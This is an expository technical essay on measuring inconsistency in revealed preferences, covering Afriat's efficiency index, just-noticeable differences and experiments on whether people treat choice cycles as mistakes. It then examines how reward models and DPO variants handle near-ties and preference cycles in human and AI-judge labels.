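Many researchers describe an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of one's income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that income is wasted only if the person could have had the same thing for less. That thing can't be utility, because no utility function fits the purchases. It could be the baskets themselves, but the saving on them need not be 20%. For the shopper with the two $10 baskets, the saving happens to be 20%, because buying each basket on the other day would have cost $16 in total instead of $20. In Echenique's own example, rescaled so that each basket costs $10, the baskets would have cost $5 and $8 on the other day. The index is again 0.8, but swapping the days would have saved 35%.

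*Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (Polisson and Quah, 2024) gives a more careful version of the money reading. For any utility function, a person overspends on a purchase if they could have spent less and been equally well off. If the index is 0.8, some utility function keeps this overspending to about 20% or less on every purchase, but no continuous and increasing one keeps it much below 20% on all of them. Our shopper overspent on Monday if they prefer Tuesday's basket, which they could have bought that day for $8, and overspent on Tuesday if they prefer Monday's. The 20% therefore describes the worst purchase, not the person's total spending, and the index doesn't identify which purchase that was.

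Echenique recommends this wording to other researchers. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) comes close to it, saying that subjects waste "up to" a fraction of each budget equal to one minus the index.

*Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index* (Dziewulski, 2020) gives this index a psychological meaning. Suppose a shopper always notices when one basket has at least λ times as much of everything as another, but may miss smaller improvements. The just-noticeable difference is the smallest λ with which a single underlying ranking can explain the purchases. It equals 1 divided by the index, so an index of 0.8 means a just-noticeable difference of 1.25, or 25% more of everything.

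We can check this with the two $10 baskets and a λ of 1.2. On Monday the shopper could have bought 1.2 times Tuesday's basket for $9.60, and would have noticed that this enlarged basket was better than Tuesday's. They took Monday's basket instead, so Monday's basket must be better than Tuesday's. The same argument applied to Tuesday's purchase gives the opposite conclusion, so a λ of 1.2 can't explain both purchases. With any λ above 1.25, the contradiction disappears because the enlarged basket costs more than $10 and the shopper couldn't have bought it. We used the same reasoning earlier for pairs in which one option is clearly better, but here "clearly better" means λ times as much.

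The two readings fit exactly the same purchases, so we can't use purchases to choose between them. Dziewulski's is more useful for inferring values because it gives the margin that a comparison needs before we can trust it. But both readings require a natural way to enlarge or shrink an option, and written answers have no equivalent of a basket with 25% more of everything.

### How consistent are people?

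In an earlier version of the paper, Dziewulski (2018) reanalysed a 2014 experiment by Syngjoo Choi and colleagues. In the experiment, 1,182 Dutch adults each chose 25 times how to divide a budget between two assets that were equally likely to pay out. Although 80% of them violated GARP at least once, the average index was 0.881. The median just-noticeable difference was 7.5%.

Dziewulski cautiously compares this with experiments on the senses, in which people need a change of about 1.7% to notice a difference in temperature and 25% for bitterness. The median is well within that range. The just-noticeable difference was also larger among people over 50, which matches the decline of taste and smell with age. However, it was larger among women than men, while experiments on taste and smell find no overall difference between the sexes.

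The perceptual reading is hard to believe for the least consistent people. For one person in ten, the just-noticeable difference was at least 48%, which would mean they could fail to notice that one portfolio pays 40% more than another whichever asset wins. It seems likelier that they misunderstood the task or made a few careless choices. Another of Dziewulski's calculations supports this. If a person's sensitivity can vary from one choice to the next, an average just-noticeable difference of only 0.5% is enough to explain the median person's choices, which suggests that most of those choices were nearly consistent and a few were not.

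Dembo estimates how often people err, assuming that each choice has a fixed probability of being a random mistake and otherwise follows the person's true ranking. The first step removes the choice that contradicts the most others and repeats this until no two choices contradict each other. The share removed tends to underestimate the error rate, because some mistakes don't contradict any other choice. In one simulation with 200 choices, the procedure flagged 39, of which 36 were real mistakes, but it missed another 18. A second step estimates the number of missed mistakes, assuming that mistakes fall evenly along the budget line.

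Dembo applied this to 47 laboratory subjects who made 50 choices each. Their median error rate was 10%, and the middle half had rates between 5% and 14.5%. The subjects were choosing how to split a budget, not choosing between two dishes, but the results suggest that the 10% in the earlier calculation is realistic. At that rate, a rule that fails anyone whose choices contain a cycle will fail most careful people, even on a modest number of choices.

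Other experiments give similar index values. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports human averages between 0.881 and 0.980 for choices under risk, and between 0.860 and 0.967 for choices that also affect other people. The four language models in the study averaged between 0.953 and 1.000 on the same kinds of task, so a language model can match or exceed human consistency.

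A good score in one setting may not predict a good score in another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares the experimental choices of 1,055 people with their supermarket purchases. The average index was about 0.94 in the experiment and, on one measure, 0.85 in the supermarket. The correlation between the two was practically zero (−0.011). If this holds more widely, an engineer can't screen labellers for consistency on one kind of question and assume they will be consistent on another.

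### Same score, different people

The economist Hal Varian once suggested treating an index below 0.95 as a failure. Echenique reports that Varian chose 0.95 for "sentimental reasons", because it is familiar from statistics, and admitted that the number had no real basis. A deeper problem with any fixed cut-off is that the index depends on how severe the worst contradictions are and hardly at all on how often contradictions occur.

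Echenique illustrates this with Alice and Bob, who each switch between two sets of tastes. With one, they spend 10% of their budget on the first of two goods and 90% on the second. With the other, they do the reverse. Alice acts on the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an index of 0.8, yet a single ranking can explain Alice's choices if we delete one of the ten, whereas we would have to delete five of Bob's.

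More data don't help, because Dembo shows that further choices can lower the index but never raise it. If people sometimes err, the index eventually settles at a value that depends on which choices they might make, not on how often they make them. Someone who errs once in a hundred choices will therefore end up with the same index as someone who errs on every third choice, if they face the same budgets and could make the same choices. A careful person may take longer to fall below a cut-off of 0.95 than to violate a ban on all cycles, but with enough data they can fail either test.

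The index also depends on the budgets. In another of Echenique's examples, a person with two unstable sets of tastes has an index of about 0.2 with one pair of price lists and no violation with another, even though the second pair only rearranges which goods are cheap. Researchers often simulate random choices from the same budgets to see what a meaningless record looks like. This is sensible, but random choice would score the same on both pairs, so the simulation would not reveal the difference. Laurens Cherchye and colleagues go further and treat random behaviour as the default, so that a record counts as evidence of utility maximisation only if its index is too high for random choice to be a likely explanation.

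Several other measures deal with some of these weaknesses:

- Varian's index shrinks each budget by a different amount and combines the results, so one bad choice matters less.
- The Houtman–Maks index is the smallest number of choices that we must delete before the rest satisfy GARP.
- The Swaps index measures how much of each budget was better than what the person bought.
- The least-squares index measures how far the purchases are from the nearest consistent ones.
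- The money pump index measures how much a trader could extract from the person's cycles, which is $4 for the two $10 baskets.

For comparisons between pairs of answers, the Houtman–Maks index seems the most natural measure, because it needs no prices and distinguishes Alice from Bob. Dembo shows that it underestimates the number of mistakes, because answers can be consistent even when some of them are mistaken. Most triples that contain a mistake, for example, have no cycle.

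The critical cost-efficiency index is easy to compute because with T purchases it can take at most about T² values, and a computer can search through them. Finding the fewest choices to delete is much harder. The problem is NP-hard, so for large records analysts usually settle for an approximation, such as repeatedly deleting the choice that contradicts the most others. Varian's index is also hard to compute in general.

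### Estimating utility from inconsistent choices

Chen, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation*, show that it is often impossible to find the utility function that comes closest to explaining the choices, even after scoring them.

They first prove that no measure of fit can be both accurate and continuous, though both properties are desirable. An accurate measure gives a perfect score if, and only if, some continuous and increasing utility function explains the purchases. With a continuous measure, a tiny change in the purchases can't cause a jump in the score.

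The shopper who bought three pears on Monday and two apples and two pears on Tuesday shows why. If the shopper had replaced a sliver of Tuesday's apple with twice as much pear, the basket would still have cost $6 that day, but slightly more than $6 at Monday's prices. The shopper couldn't have afforded it on Monday, so the purchases would no longer violate GARP. This is true however small the change, and the altered purchases should always get a perfect score. A continuous measure must therefore give the original purchases a perfect score too, even though they violate GARP.

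The critical cost-efficiency index, Varian's index, the Swaps index and the least-squares index are continuous but inaccurate. The Houtman–Maks index is accurate, but it jumps from zero to one deletion when the sliver disappears. The inaccuracy of the four continuous indices is mild in practice, because Chen and colleagues show that when any of them gives a perfect score, an arbitrarily small change to the purchases would make the purchases consistent.

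The difficulty with estimation is more serious. If the purchases violate GARP, no continuous and increasing utility function fits best under Varian's index, the Swaps index or the least-squares index, because another such function always fits slightly better. The same is true of the critical cost-efficiency index for all but a rare set of purchases. An analyst can avoid the problem by considering only a narrower class of functions, such as those consistent with risk-averse expected utility, but the estimate then depends partly on the class chosen.

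Chen and colleagues propose a way to draw conclusions without choosing a single best-fitting utility function. Basket x counts as robustly preferred to y if every utility function that fits the purchases well enough ranks x at least as high as y. They apply this to American households' drink purchases and estimate how much more of other drinks would compensate a household for a 25% cut in soda. The estimates were broadly similar under three measures of fit (critical cost-efficiency, Varian and Houtman–Maks), and Varian's gave the narrowest range.

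Within a cycle, however, the method's conclusions can depend on differences too small to justify a judgement about what someone values. In the example of the two $10 baskets, each counts as at least as good as the other at an index of 0.8, so the method declares a tie. If the shopper had bought a fifteenth of an apple less and a thirtieth of a pear more on Monday, that basket would still have cost $10 that day, but $7.90 instead of $8 on Tuesday. The preference shown on Monday would then be the weaker of the two contradictory ones, so the method would drop it and rank Tuesday's basket higher. If the shopper had instead bought a fifteenth of an apple more and a thirtieth of a pear less, the method would rank Monday's basket higher.

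With a finite set of answers and no prices, a best-fitting ranking always exists, because there are only finitely many rankings to try. But it may not be unique: for the canteen cycle of soup, curry and salad, three rankings fit equally well.

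## Do people regard their inconsistent choices as mistakes?

When three rankings fit a cycle of three choices equally well, an observer could show the person those choices and ask which one they would change. If they readily name one, they probably have a ranking and made that choice by mistake. If they stand by all three, they may not have a ranking.

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, wrote in 1954 that he had "corrected an error" by reversing one of his own preferences. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) describes a similar reaction among Tversky's students, who often chose in cycles but endorsed transitivity when he pointed this out. But students may agree with a professor for reasons other than believing they made a mistake, and later researchers have tried to rule those reasons out.

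### Choosing the rules first

Nielsen and Rehbeck's *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) reports a three-stage experiment with 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University. In the first stage, subjects decided which rules, or axioms, they wanted their choices to follow. Under one rule, transitivity, a subject who takes A over B and B over C gets A when the choice is between A and C. The letters stood for money lotteries that subjects had not yet seen. For each rule, subjects could have it applied to make the choice for them or make the choice themselves.

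These decisions could affect subjects' pay. At the end, Nielsen and Rehbeck drew one decision at random, and if it concerned a rule, anyone who had selected that rule received the lottery it picked. Subjects therefore had a reason to select a rule only if they expected to like its choices or wanted to save effort. To find out how many people would accept any rule they were offered, Nielsen and Rehbeck added control axioms, each the opposite of a real one. The opposite of transitivity picks C over A for someone who chose A over B and B over C. About 85% of subjects selected the real axioms and about 10% selected the opposites. For transitivity, the figures were 83% and 11%.

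In the second stage, subjects made 33 choices between lotteries, including ones that had led people to violate the axioms in earlier studies. Subjects who had selected an axiom were no more likely to follow it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for subjects who had not selected it. Of the subjects who wanted to be transitive, 43% violated transitivity at least once.

In the third stage, subjects saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and the lotteries they had chosen. They could change their choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave both unchanged.

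| Rule | Violations | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left as it was | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six axioms | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Opposite of transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% | 27% |

The "other" column covers people who changed both their choices and the rule, or who revised their choices but still broke the rule. For transitivity, 27 of the 41 violations ended with the subject changing their choices, and only two with the subject dropping the rule. Nobody rearranged transitive choices to fit the opposite rule. This is good evidence that people regard cyclic choices as mistakes, though it comes from a small number of cases.

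The 37% of violations that subjects left alone are harder to interpret, because leaving a conflict alone doesn't always mean standing by it. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that subjects got tired. In a second version of the experiment, where subjects had to pay $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33% of their first conflicts unresolved but 65% of their last.

### A reanalysis and a new experiment

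Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reproduced these figures from the original data but objected to the analysis. Nielsen and Rehbeck had pooled six axioms and counted every violation separately, so people with many violations counted for more. Bayle and colleagues instead calculated the share of each person's violations that they corrected by changing their choices, and compared each axiom with its opposite. They found a clear difference for only two axioms, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second, which is condition α when people pick a single option, taking away an option someone didn't pick shouldn't change their choice.

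Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't regard violations of the other four axioms as mistakes. This seems reasonable for the independence axiom, which concerns mixtures of gambles. When Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it on 500 people online, subjects changed their choices in 31% of violations of the axiom and 31% of violations of its opposite. But the conclusion is doubtful for the consistency axiom, which requires a person to answer the same question the same way twice. Subjects changed their choices in 79% of those violations, more than for any other axiom. Only seven violations of the opposite of consistency were available for comparison, and Bayle and colleagues accept that the question needs a larger sample.

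A new experiment, with 451 Americans online, tested only independence of irrelevant alternatives. People were again more likely to correct violations of the axiom than of its opposite, but the rates were only 21% and 7%. The rate for the axiom was 71% in the original laboratory data. In the new experiment, 78% of participants selected the axiom and 51% selected its opposite, which suggests that many weren't reading carefully.

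Bayle and colleagues did not retest transitivity because too few people select its opposite and then break it. The transitivity result still rests on the original 41 violations, most of which probably came from one of the three tests, a price list. Cycles were rare in the other two, where one lottery was clearly best. A price list typically compares one lottery with a series of rising sums of money. Someone who takes $5 over the lottery, but the lottery over $6, has made a cycle, since they surely prefer $6 to $5. Most people would see the problem at once, but we would also expect these choices from someone who finds the lottery about as good as $5 or $6 and can't tell which is better.

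### People who keep their cycles

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They changed the design for 237 subjects in Bonn. They left out the opposite rules, which they thought made the real axioms look better by comparison, and let subjects revisit all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also used lotteries that give people a reason to choose in a cycle:

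| Lottery | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | €24 | €5 | €5 |
| Medium | €14 | €14 | €3 |
| Safe | €9 | €9 | €9 |

A single draw decides which column pays out. Someone who hates to miss out may take medium over risky to avoid getting €5 instead of €14, and safe over medium to avoid getting €3 instead of €9. But they may also take risky over safe to avoid getting €9 instead of €24. In a 1991 experiment by Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden, 21 of 100 subjects made this cycle of choices. No single ranking explains such a person's choices, because how much they like a lottery depends on what they turned down to get it.

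Herweg and colleagues called a violation of an axiom intentional if the person kept it and, at the end, didn't want the axiom to choose for them. They called it a mistake if the person corrected it and did want the axiom to choose. Of the 67 people who violated transitivity, 30 did so intentionally and 11 by mistake, so 73% of those who fit either definition did so intentionally. The other 26 fit neither. Some of them corrected their choices but still didn't want the axiom to choose for them.

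These definitions make it easier for a violation to count as intentional than as a mistake. A subject who never selected the rule and then clicked through the last stage without changing anything has violated transitivity "intentionally", whereas a violation counts as a mistake only if the subject does something. And declining the rule may only mean that a person likes to make their own choices, as Nielsen and Rehbeck point out people generally do. When Herweg and colleagues counted only subjects who had selected the rule at the start, the intentional share fell to a little under half. But tiredness can't explain every intentional violation. Across all four axioms they studied, 29% of intentional violations came from people who changed their minds about the rule in the last stage.

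Regret doesn't seem to be the main reason for the cycles either. Herweg and colleagues showed another 112 people the same lotteries without telling them which payoffs went together, which should have made regret less likely. But the share of people who violated transitivity rose from 28% to 45%, and 83% of the clear-cut violations were intentional.

### Reconsidering retirement plans

Benjamin and colleagues asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments that would determine how much they could spend each year in retirement. They then showed the students where their choices conflicted and let them reconsider. Two to four weeks later, 237 of the students repeated the procedure.

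When a student's choices formed a cycle, Benjamin and colleagues explained that they couldn't work out how to rank the options, and invited the student to rank them or tick a box to refuse. Students gave a ranking 73% of the time. Among students who came back, cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible cases at the start to 5.3% at the end of the second session.

This fall is less impressive than it looks because a ranking can't contain a cycle, so anyone who accepted the invitation to rank made their choices transitive, whatever they thought of transitivity. Not all the students found cycles absurd, either. When Benjamin and colleagues described a game-show winner who prefers the first pile of prizes to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first, just over half the students said they could imagine feeling that way.

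Correcting the choices in one session also did little to prevent cycles in the next. The average student had 1.1 cycles at the start of the first session, 0.1 at the end of it, and 0.8 at the start of the second. Most students faced different sums of money the second time, so they weren't simply repeating their old choices.

### Errors or near-ties?

Nielsen and Rehbeck acknowledge that their experiment can't identify indifference. Some of the mistakes they count may therefore be near-ties that the person settled one way at first and another way later.

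The person in the earlier example values a above b and b above c, but settles both near-ties by tossing a coin. If the tosses produce a cycle, the person may agree on seeing it that something is wrong and switch one of the two choices. They would have to switch both to reach their true ranking, but one switch already removes the cycle, so they have no reason to go on. Nielsen and Rehbeck would count that one switch as a corrected mistake, though it leaves the person with a wrong ranking.

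If reconsidering brings people closer to a benchmark they already had, their revised choices should match from one session to the next. Benjamin and colleagues compared the choices of students who faced the same sums in both sessions, and found that 72.5% matched before revision and 77.7% after. The students had removed nearly all their cycles, yet more than a fifth of their revised choices still differed between sessions. Near-ties, inattention or a change of mind could explain these differences.

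Benjamin and colleagues also asked students for their reasons. When students changed a choice because they had answered two versions of the same question differently, they said 46% of the time that they had made a mistake. They said 38% of the time that answering the questions had changed what they wanted, so the revised choice may not reflect a preference they held before. They said the options were equally good only 9% of the time. Students who refused to rank options in a cycle gave that reason 15% of the time, but 46% of the time they said they didn't know which option they preferred, which a person might also say about two options they can't tell apart.

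Asking people how confident they are in their choices may not show whether they regard them as mistakes. In experiments with more than 4,000 people, *When Are Decisions Improvable?* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) found that low confidence often doesn't mean people think they chose badly. They may be nearly indifferent between the options, unsure what they value, or worried that a gamble won't pay off.

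Bernheim and colleagues also distinguish mistakes from "improvable" choices, which someone with the same goals who could calculate perfectly would make differently. If a shortcut is worth taking because it saves effort, the resulting choice is improvable but not a mistake. For example, the shopper who ignores a few cents because they aren't worth the bother departs from a benchmark but has no reason to regret it.

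### The pressure to look consistent

People may also revise their choices because they think the experimenter wants them to. Nielsen and Rehbeck also showed subjects opposite rules, and found that most subjects don't accept every rule they see. But Benjamin and colleagues object that transitivity is attractive because it is simple, and that an absurd alternative gives subjects no reason to doubt it. Earlier experimenters who presented arguments both for and against the axioms found much weaker support for them.

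Benjamin and colleagues used a different safeguard. About half the pairs of choices they asked students to reconsider were already consistent. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46% of the inconsistent pairs, so they weren't changing answers just because someone asked. For inconsistent pairs, however, the researchers told students that they had chosen one option "but in another question" had chosen the other, and they admit that "but" hints at an error. They also had no such check for cycles.

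Zachary Breig and Paul Feldman avoided the problem by letting subjects revise choices between gambles without mentioning any rule. Benjamin and colleagues report that after these revisions, an index of consistency with expected utility theory rose from 0.68 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect. So people correct some inconsistencies unprompted, but the increase was only about a quarter of what full consistency would have required. It may understate what people would correct, since subjects could revise only some of their choices.

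### From gambles to values

All these experiments used choices about money, mostly gambles. Gambles involve arithmetic, so a person who reconsiders may find that they misjudged a probability or overlooked a payoff. A labeller deciding between an honest answer and a kind one has no such calculation to check. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest using their method to study attitudes to fairness, but did not do so themselves. Until someone does, the finding that people regard cycles between lotteries as mistakes is weak evidence that they would regard cycles between values the same way.

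The retirement experiment gives a reason for caution, because students corrected most kinds of inconsistency but not one that concerned an option they had already turned down. Their choice between a cautious and a risky investment sometimes depended on whether they had earlier rejected a safe one. The rate of this inconsistency was 13.9% at the start and 14.2% at the end. Moral choices often depend on the past in a similar way. Someone might choose work over a friend's party, but the party over work if they had promised to go. An observer who didn't know about the promise would see a contradiction, but the person would be right not to change either choice.

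## What do present methods of learning from human preferences do with near-ties and cycles?

An engineer who trains a reward model rarely asks labellers to reconsider their choices, so what becomes of a near-tie or a cycle depends on the fitting method. Most methods start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers answer x to answer y with probability

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

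where r is the reward. This is the logistic function of the gap in reward. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. It is Luce's 1959 rule for two options in another form. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward is the logarithm of an answer's "strength", which plays the part of Luce's utility.

The engineer then looks for the rewards that make the recorded labels most probable. If each answer's reward can be set separately, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's expected number of wins equal to its number of wins in the data. When every pair appears equally often, the rewards therefore depend only on how many comparisons each answer won, and an answer with more wins gets a higher reward. A real reward model is a neural network that must also score answers nobody has compared, so it matches the win totals only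 roughly.

### Why the fit hides a cycle

Scores always put answers in a ranking, possibly with ties, so a fitted reward model can't represent a cycle. Suppose a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each 60 times in 100. Every answer wins 60 comparisons against one rival and 40 against the other, or 100 out of 200, so the three fitted scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. The scores would be the same if every pair had split 50–50, so an engineer who looks only at the scores can't distinguish a cycle from indifference.

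A goodness-of-fit test can distinguish the cyclic data from the 50–50 data. For each pair, the fitted Bradley–Terry model predicts 50 wins each way, but the cyclic data have 60 and 40. Pearson's chi-square statistic adds up the squared differences, each divided by the expected count, which gives 10²/50 + 10²/50 = 4 for each pair and 12 for all three. The test has one degree of freedom because the data contain three free percentages and the model has two free gaps between scores. If the Bradley–Terry model were true, a statistic of 12 or more would occur in about one in 1,900 data sets. For the 50–50 data, the statistic is zero.

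This test needs several labels for each pair, and pairs that connect in a loop. If each question comes with only two answers, the data can't contain a cycle between answers, so neither this test nor a search for cycles can find anything.

### Near-ties as noise

The Bradley–Terry model treats every choice of the worse answer as noise, which fades gradually as the gap between the answers widens. With a threshold, the noise stops abruptly. One example is the person who can tell a from c but can't tell b from either, and who tosses a coin when unsure. Over 100 choices from each pair, a and b split 50–50, b and c split 50–50, and a beats c every time. That gives a 150 wins, b 100 and c 50, so the fitted model puts them in the right order. But it predicts that a beats b and b beats c about 68% of the time each, rather than 50%, and that a beats c about 82% of the time, rather than 100%.

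The model can't do better because its log odds are additive. If a and b are evenly matched, and b and c are too, then a and c must also be evenly matched. In a threshold model, two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

With a fixed threshold, a better option does at least as well against every rival as a worse option does, so if every pair appears equally often, the better option can't have fewer expected wins. A Bradley–Terry fit can therefore recover the ranking of someone with limited discrimination from enough balanced data, even though it misdescribes how they choose.

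The sizes of the gaps are less reliable, and they matter when the engineer trains a language model on the scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* sets out the standard objective, under which the ideal trained model multiplies the original model's odds of one answer against another by e^(gap/λ), where λ is the penalty for departing from the original model. The fitted gap between a and b is about 0.76, so with λ at 0.1, the trained model would multiply the odds of a against b by nearly 2,000, although the person can't tell the two answers apart.

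The goodness-of-fit test rejects the model even more firmly on these data than on the cyclic data, with a chi-square of about 52. A poor fit is therefore no evidence of a cycle, and the engineer has to look at the majorities to find one. In the first example they form a cycle from a to b to c and back to a, while here the only majority is for a over c.

### Giving ties a probability

If labellers can say that two answers are equally good, the model must include a probability for that reply. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses two old extensions of Bradley–Terry. In the first (Rao and Kupper, 1967), a judge perceives the gap in reward with some noise and declares a tie if the perceived gap is below a "threshold of sensory perception", α. The probability that x wins is the logistic function of r(x) − r(y) − α, and the probability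 of a tie is whatever remains after both kinds of win. If the rewards and α grow in proportion, the noise becomes negligible and the model approaches Luce's sharp threshold.

Davidson's 1970 model keeps the ratio of the two win probabilities the same as in Bradley–Terry. It has no explicit threshold, and instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the win probabilities. The table shows both models with Chen and colleagues' settings, under which equally good answers tie half the time.

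| Gap in reward | Bradley–Terry: better answer wins | Rao–Kupper: wins | Rao–Kupper: tie | Davidson: wins | Davidson: tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 71% | 25% | 53% | 39% |
| 4 | 98% | 95% | 5% | 78% | 21% |

Many engineers discard near-ties instead. Chen and colleagues quote the developers of Llama 3, a language model from Meta, who "discard samples with similar responses". This can lose information about the ranking. Suppose a labeller prefers a to c but calls a and b a tie, and b and c a tie. If the same threshold applies to all three pairs, b must lie between a and c. If b were at least as good as a, it would be more than a threshold above c, and the labeller would have preferred b to c. If b were no better than c, the labeller would have preferred a to b. An engineer who discards the ties keeps only the preference for a over c and learns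 nothing about b.

Chen and colleagues tested the two models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations and scored them with an automatic quality measure. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations made a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores made a near-tie. On new pairs, ordinary DPO trained on clear pairs alone recognised 87% of clear pairs but only 33% of near-ties. The Rao–Kupper version, trained on both, recognised 75% of clear pairs and 72% of near-ties. Its overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO.

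Adding near-ties to ordinary DPO, each with a nominal winner, made the translations worse. Marking the same pairs as ties in the new versions of DPO did not hurt performance, and it kept the trained models closer to the original model. The experiment used an automatic measure to identify ties, so it shows that the models can use ties but not that those ties would match the pairs people find hard to tell apart.

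*Reward Lightning* (2026) trains a reward model on human judgements of generated video clips, and reports that plain Bradley–Terry often gives substantially different scores to clips that people judged equal. A version that allows for ties keeps those differences near zero.

### A fit that a cycle can stop

Luce's sharp threshold can also be built directly into the fit. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (Benavoli and Azzimonti, 2026) starts from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over possible utility functions. In its example, functions that give similar options similar utilities are more probable. If the person says x is better than y, the method keeps only the functions in which x's utility exceeds y's by more than δ. If the person says they can't tell two options apart, it keeps only those in which the two utilities differ by at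 most δ. The estimate averages over the remaining functions.

In one example, a simulated person, Alice, chooses between home temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. She notices a difference in utility only if it exceeds 0.025. Given 19 pairs, she states a preference in 17 and says she can't tell the difference in the other two, 15 versus 19 degrees and 19 versus 21. The method infers that she very probably prefers 20 degrees to 18, although none of the pairs included 18. Her answers leave it unclear whether she could tell 13 from 18. With 40 pairs, the method infers that she probably couldn't.

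A cycle of strict preferences would rule out every utility function, so this calculation would have none left to average and couldn't go ahead, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit could. But when people must pick one option even if they can't tell the two apart, Benavoli and Azzimonti switch to a formula in which the chance of picking the better option rises smoothly with the difference in utility. Cycles are then improbable but still possible, so the fit goes ahead even on cyclic data.

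### Deleting the cycles

Other engineers remove cycles before they compute any rewards. They draw a graph with an arrow from the preferred answer to the other in each comparison, then look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal leaves no cycle. As with the Houtman–Maks index, they usually approximate this set, by putting the answers in a plausible order and deleting the arrows that point against it.

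Most of this work concerns AI judges, language models that compare answers in place of human labellers. In *Voting with the Graph*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare every pair among four answers to each question. GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0% of questions and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%, compared with 62.5% expected from random choices. The method removes the comparisons that cause cycles and scores each answer by its remaining wins minus losses. A language model trained on these scores reached 52.9 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, compared with 51.6 for a baseline that kept the raw comparisons and 52.0 for Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each figure has a margin of error of about one point, so the benefit is small and uncertain.

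Earlier results are similar. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, found cycles in 64% of GPT-4o's comparison graphs for programming problems and 38% for mathematics problems, with ten answers to each problem. They also combined the graphs of three small judges to select the best answers. Deleting cycles from the combined graphs raised the average score over five benchmarks from 54.87 to 56.05. They proved that, with enough graphs, their method recovers the true order with high probability if errors are independent and each comparison is wrong less than half the time.

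That proof assumes a true order exists, which is a safe assumption for programming and mathematics, where some answers are right and others wrong. *Voting with the Graph* likewise assumes that cycles come mainly from random error. If a judge follows a rule that generates cycles, as some of Tversky's subjects did, deleting an arrow removes a real feature of its judgements. Repeating the comparisons would help distinguish systematic cycles from random ones, because systematic cycles should recur among the same options more often.

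Deletion can also create an unsupported ranking. If a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each answer has one win and one loss, so the order depends on how the program breaks ties. If the program orders them a, b, c, it deletes c's win over a and gives the answers scores of 1, 0 and −1. Bradley–Terry would give them equal scores, which seems more defensible.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, rank the answers within a cycle by their number of wins and treat equal numbers as a tie. They used this method to clean the training data for an AI judge, and kept about 80% of it. The share of answers in non-transitive patterns in the judge's preferences fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but the judge's agreement with human judgements rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

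Yu and colleagues' measure of non-transitivity also counts some near-ties as cycles. If the judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places, they record a tie and draw arrows both ways. A judge with a clear ranking and a threshold might tie a with b and b with c, but prefer a to c. The arrows then lead from a to c, from c to b, and from b back to a, so all three answers count as non-transitive, although no strict preference conflicts with the ranking. A search for cycles among strict preferences alone would find none.

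Whichever cleaning method an engineer uses, the cleaned data is guaranteed to pass an acyclicity test, so the engineer has to test for consistency before cleaning the data.

### Cycles that belong to nobody

Deletion is hardest to defend when the labels come from several people. The three labellers described earlier each ranked the options consistently, but their pooled rankings formed a cycle of two-to-one majorities. An engineer who deletes one of these majorities as an error overrules two labellers who made no mistake.

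Pooling can also hide cycles in a single labeller's choices. If two labellers rank the answers a, b, c and a third chooses in a cycle, the majorities follow the first two and the pooled data pass the test. If two labellers choose in opposite cycles, their choices cancel out and the pooled data look like indifference. So a test on pooled data doesn't show whether each labeller is consistent. Testing that requires knowing who gave each label, and each labeller must have compared pairs that could form a cycle, such as a with b, b with c, and c with a.

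Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, study how often consistent people produce a majority cycle. Three answers have six possible rankings, and in a simulation about 6% of random mixes of these rankings produced a cycle. If at least three labellers draw their rankings at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. This remains true when some answers are more popular than others, as long as their popularity stays within fixed bounds. The result is less alarming because the cycle may involve only mediocre answers that nobody would want a system to give.

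They also prove that, without exact ties, some reward function agrees with every majority if and only if the majorities contain no cycle. But the Bradley–Terry fit may not find it. Suppose three people rank the answers a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Majorities of three to two prefer a to b and a to c, and everyone prefers b to c, so there is no cycle. Counting wins over all pairs gives a 6, b 7 and c 2, so the fit puts b first. Putting b first isn't obviously bad, since b is nobody's last choice and a is the last choice of two people. But the fit weighs people against each other by a rule that the engineer may not realise they have adopted.

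The survey reports a more troubling theorem by Ge and colleagues. When the reward must be a weighted sum of the answers' features, a Bradley–Terry fit can rank one answer above another that everyone prefers.

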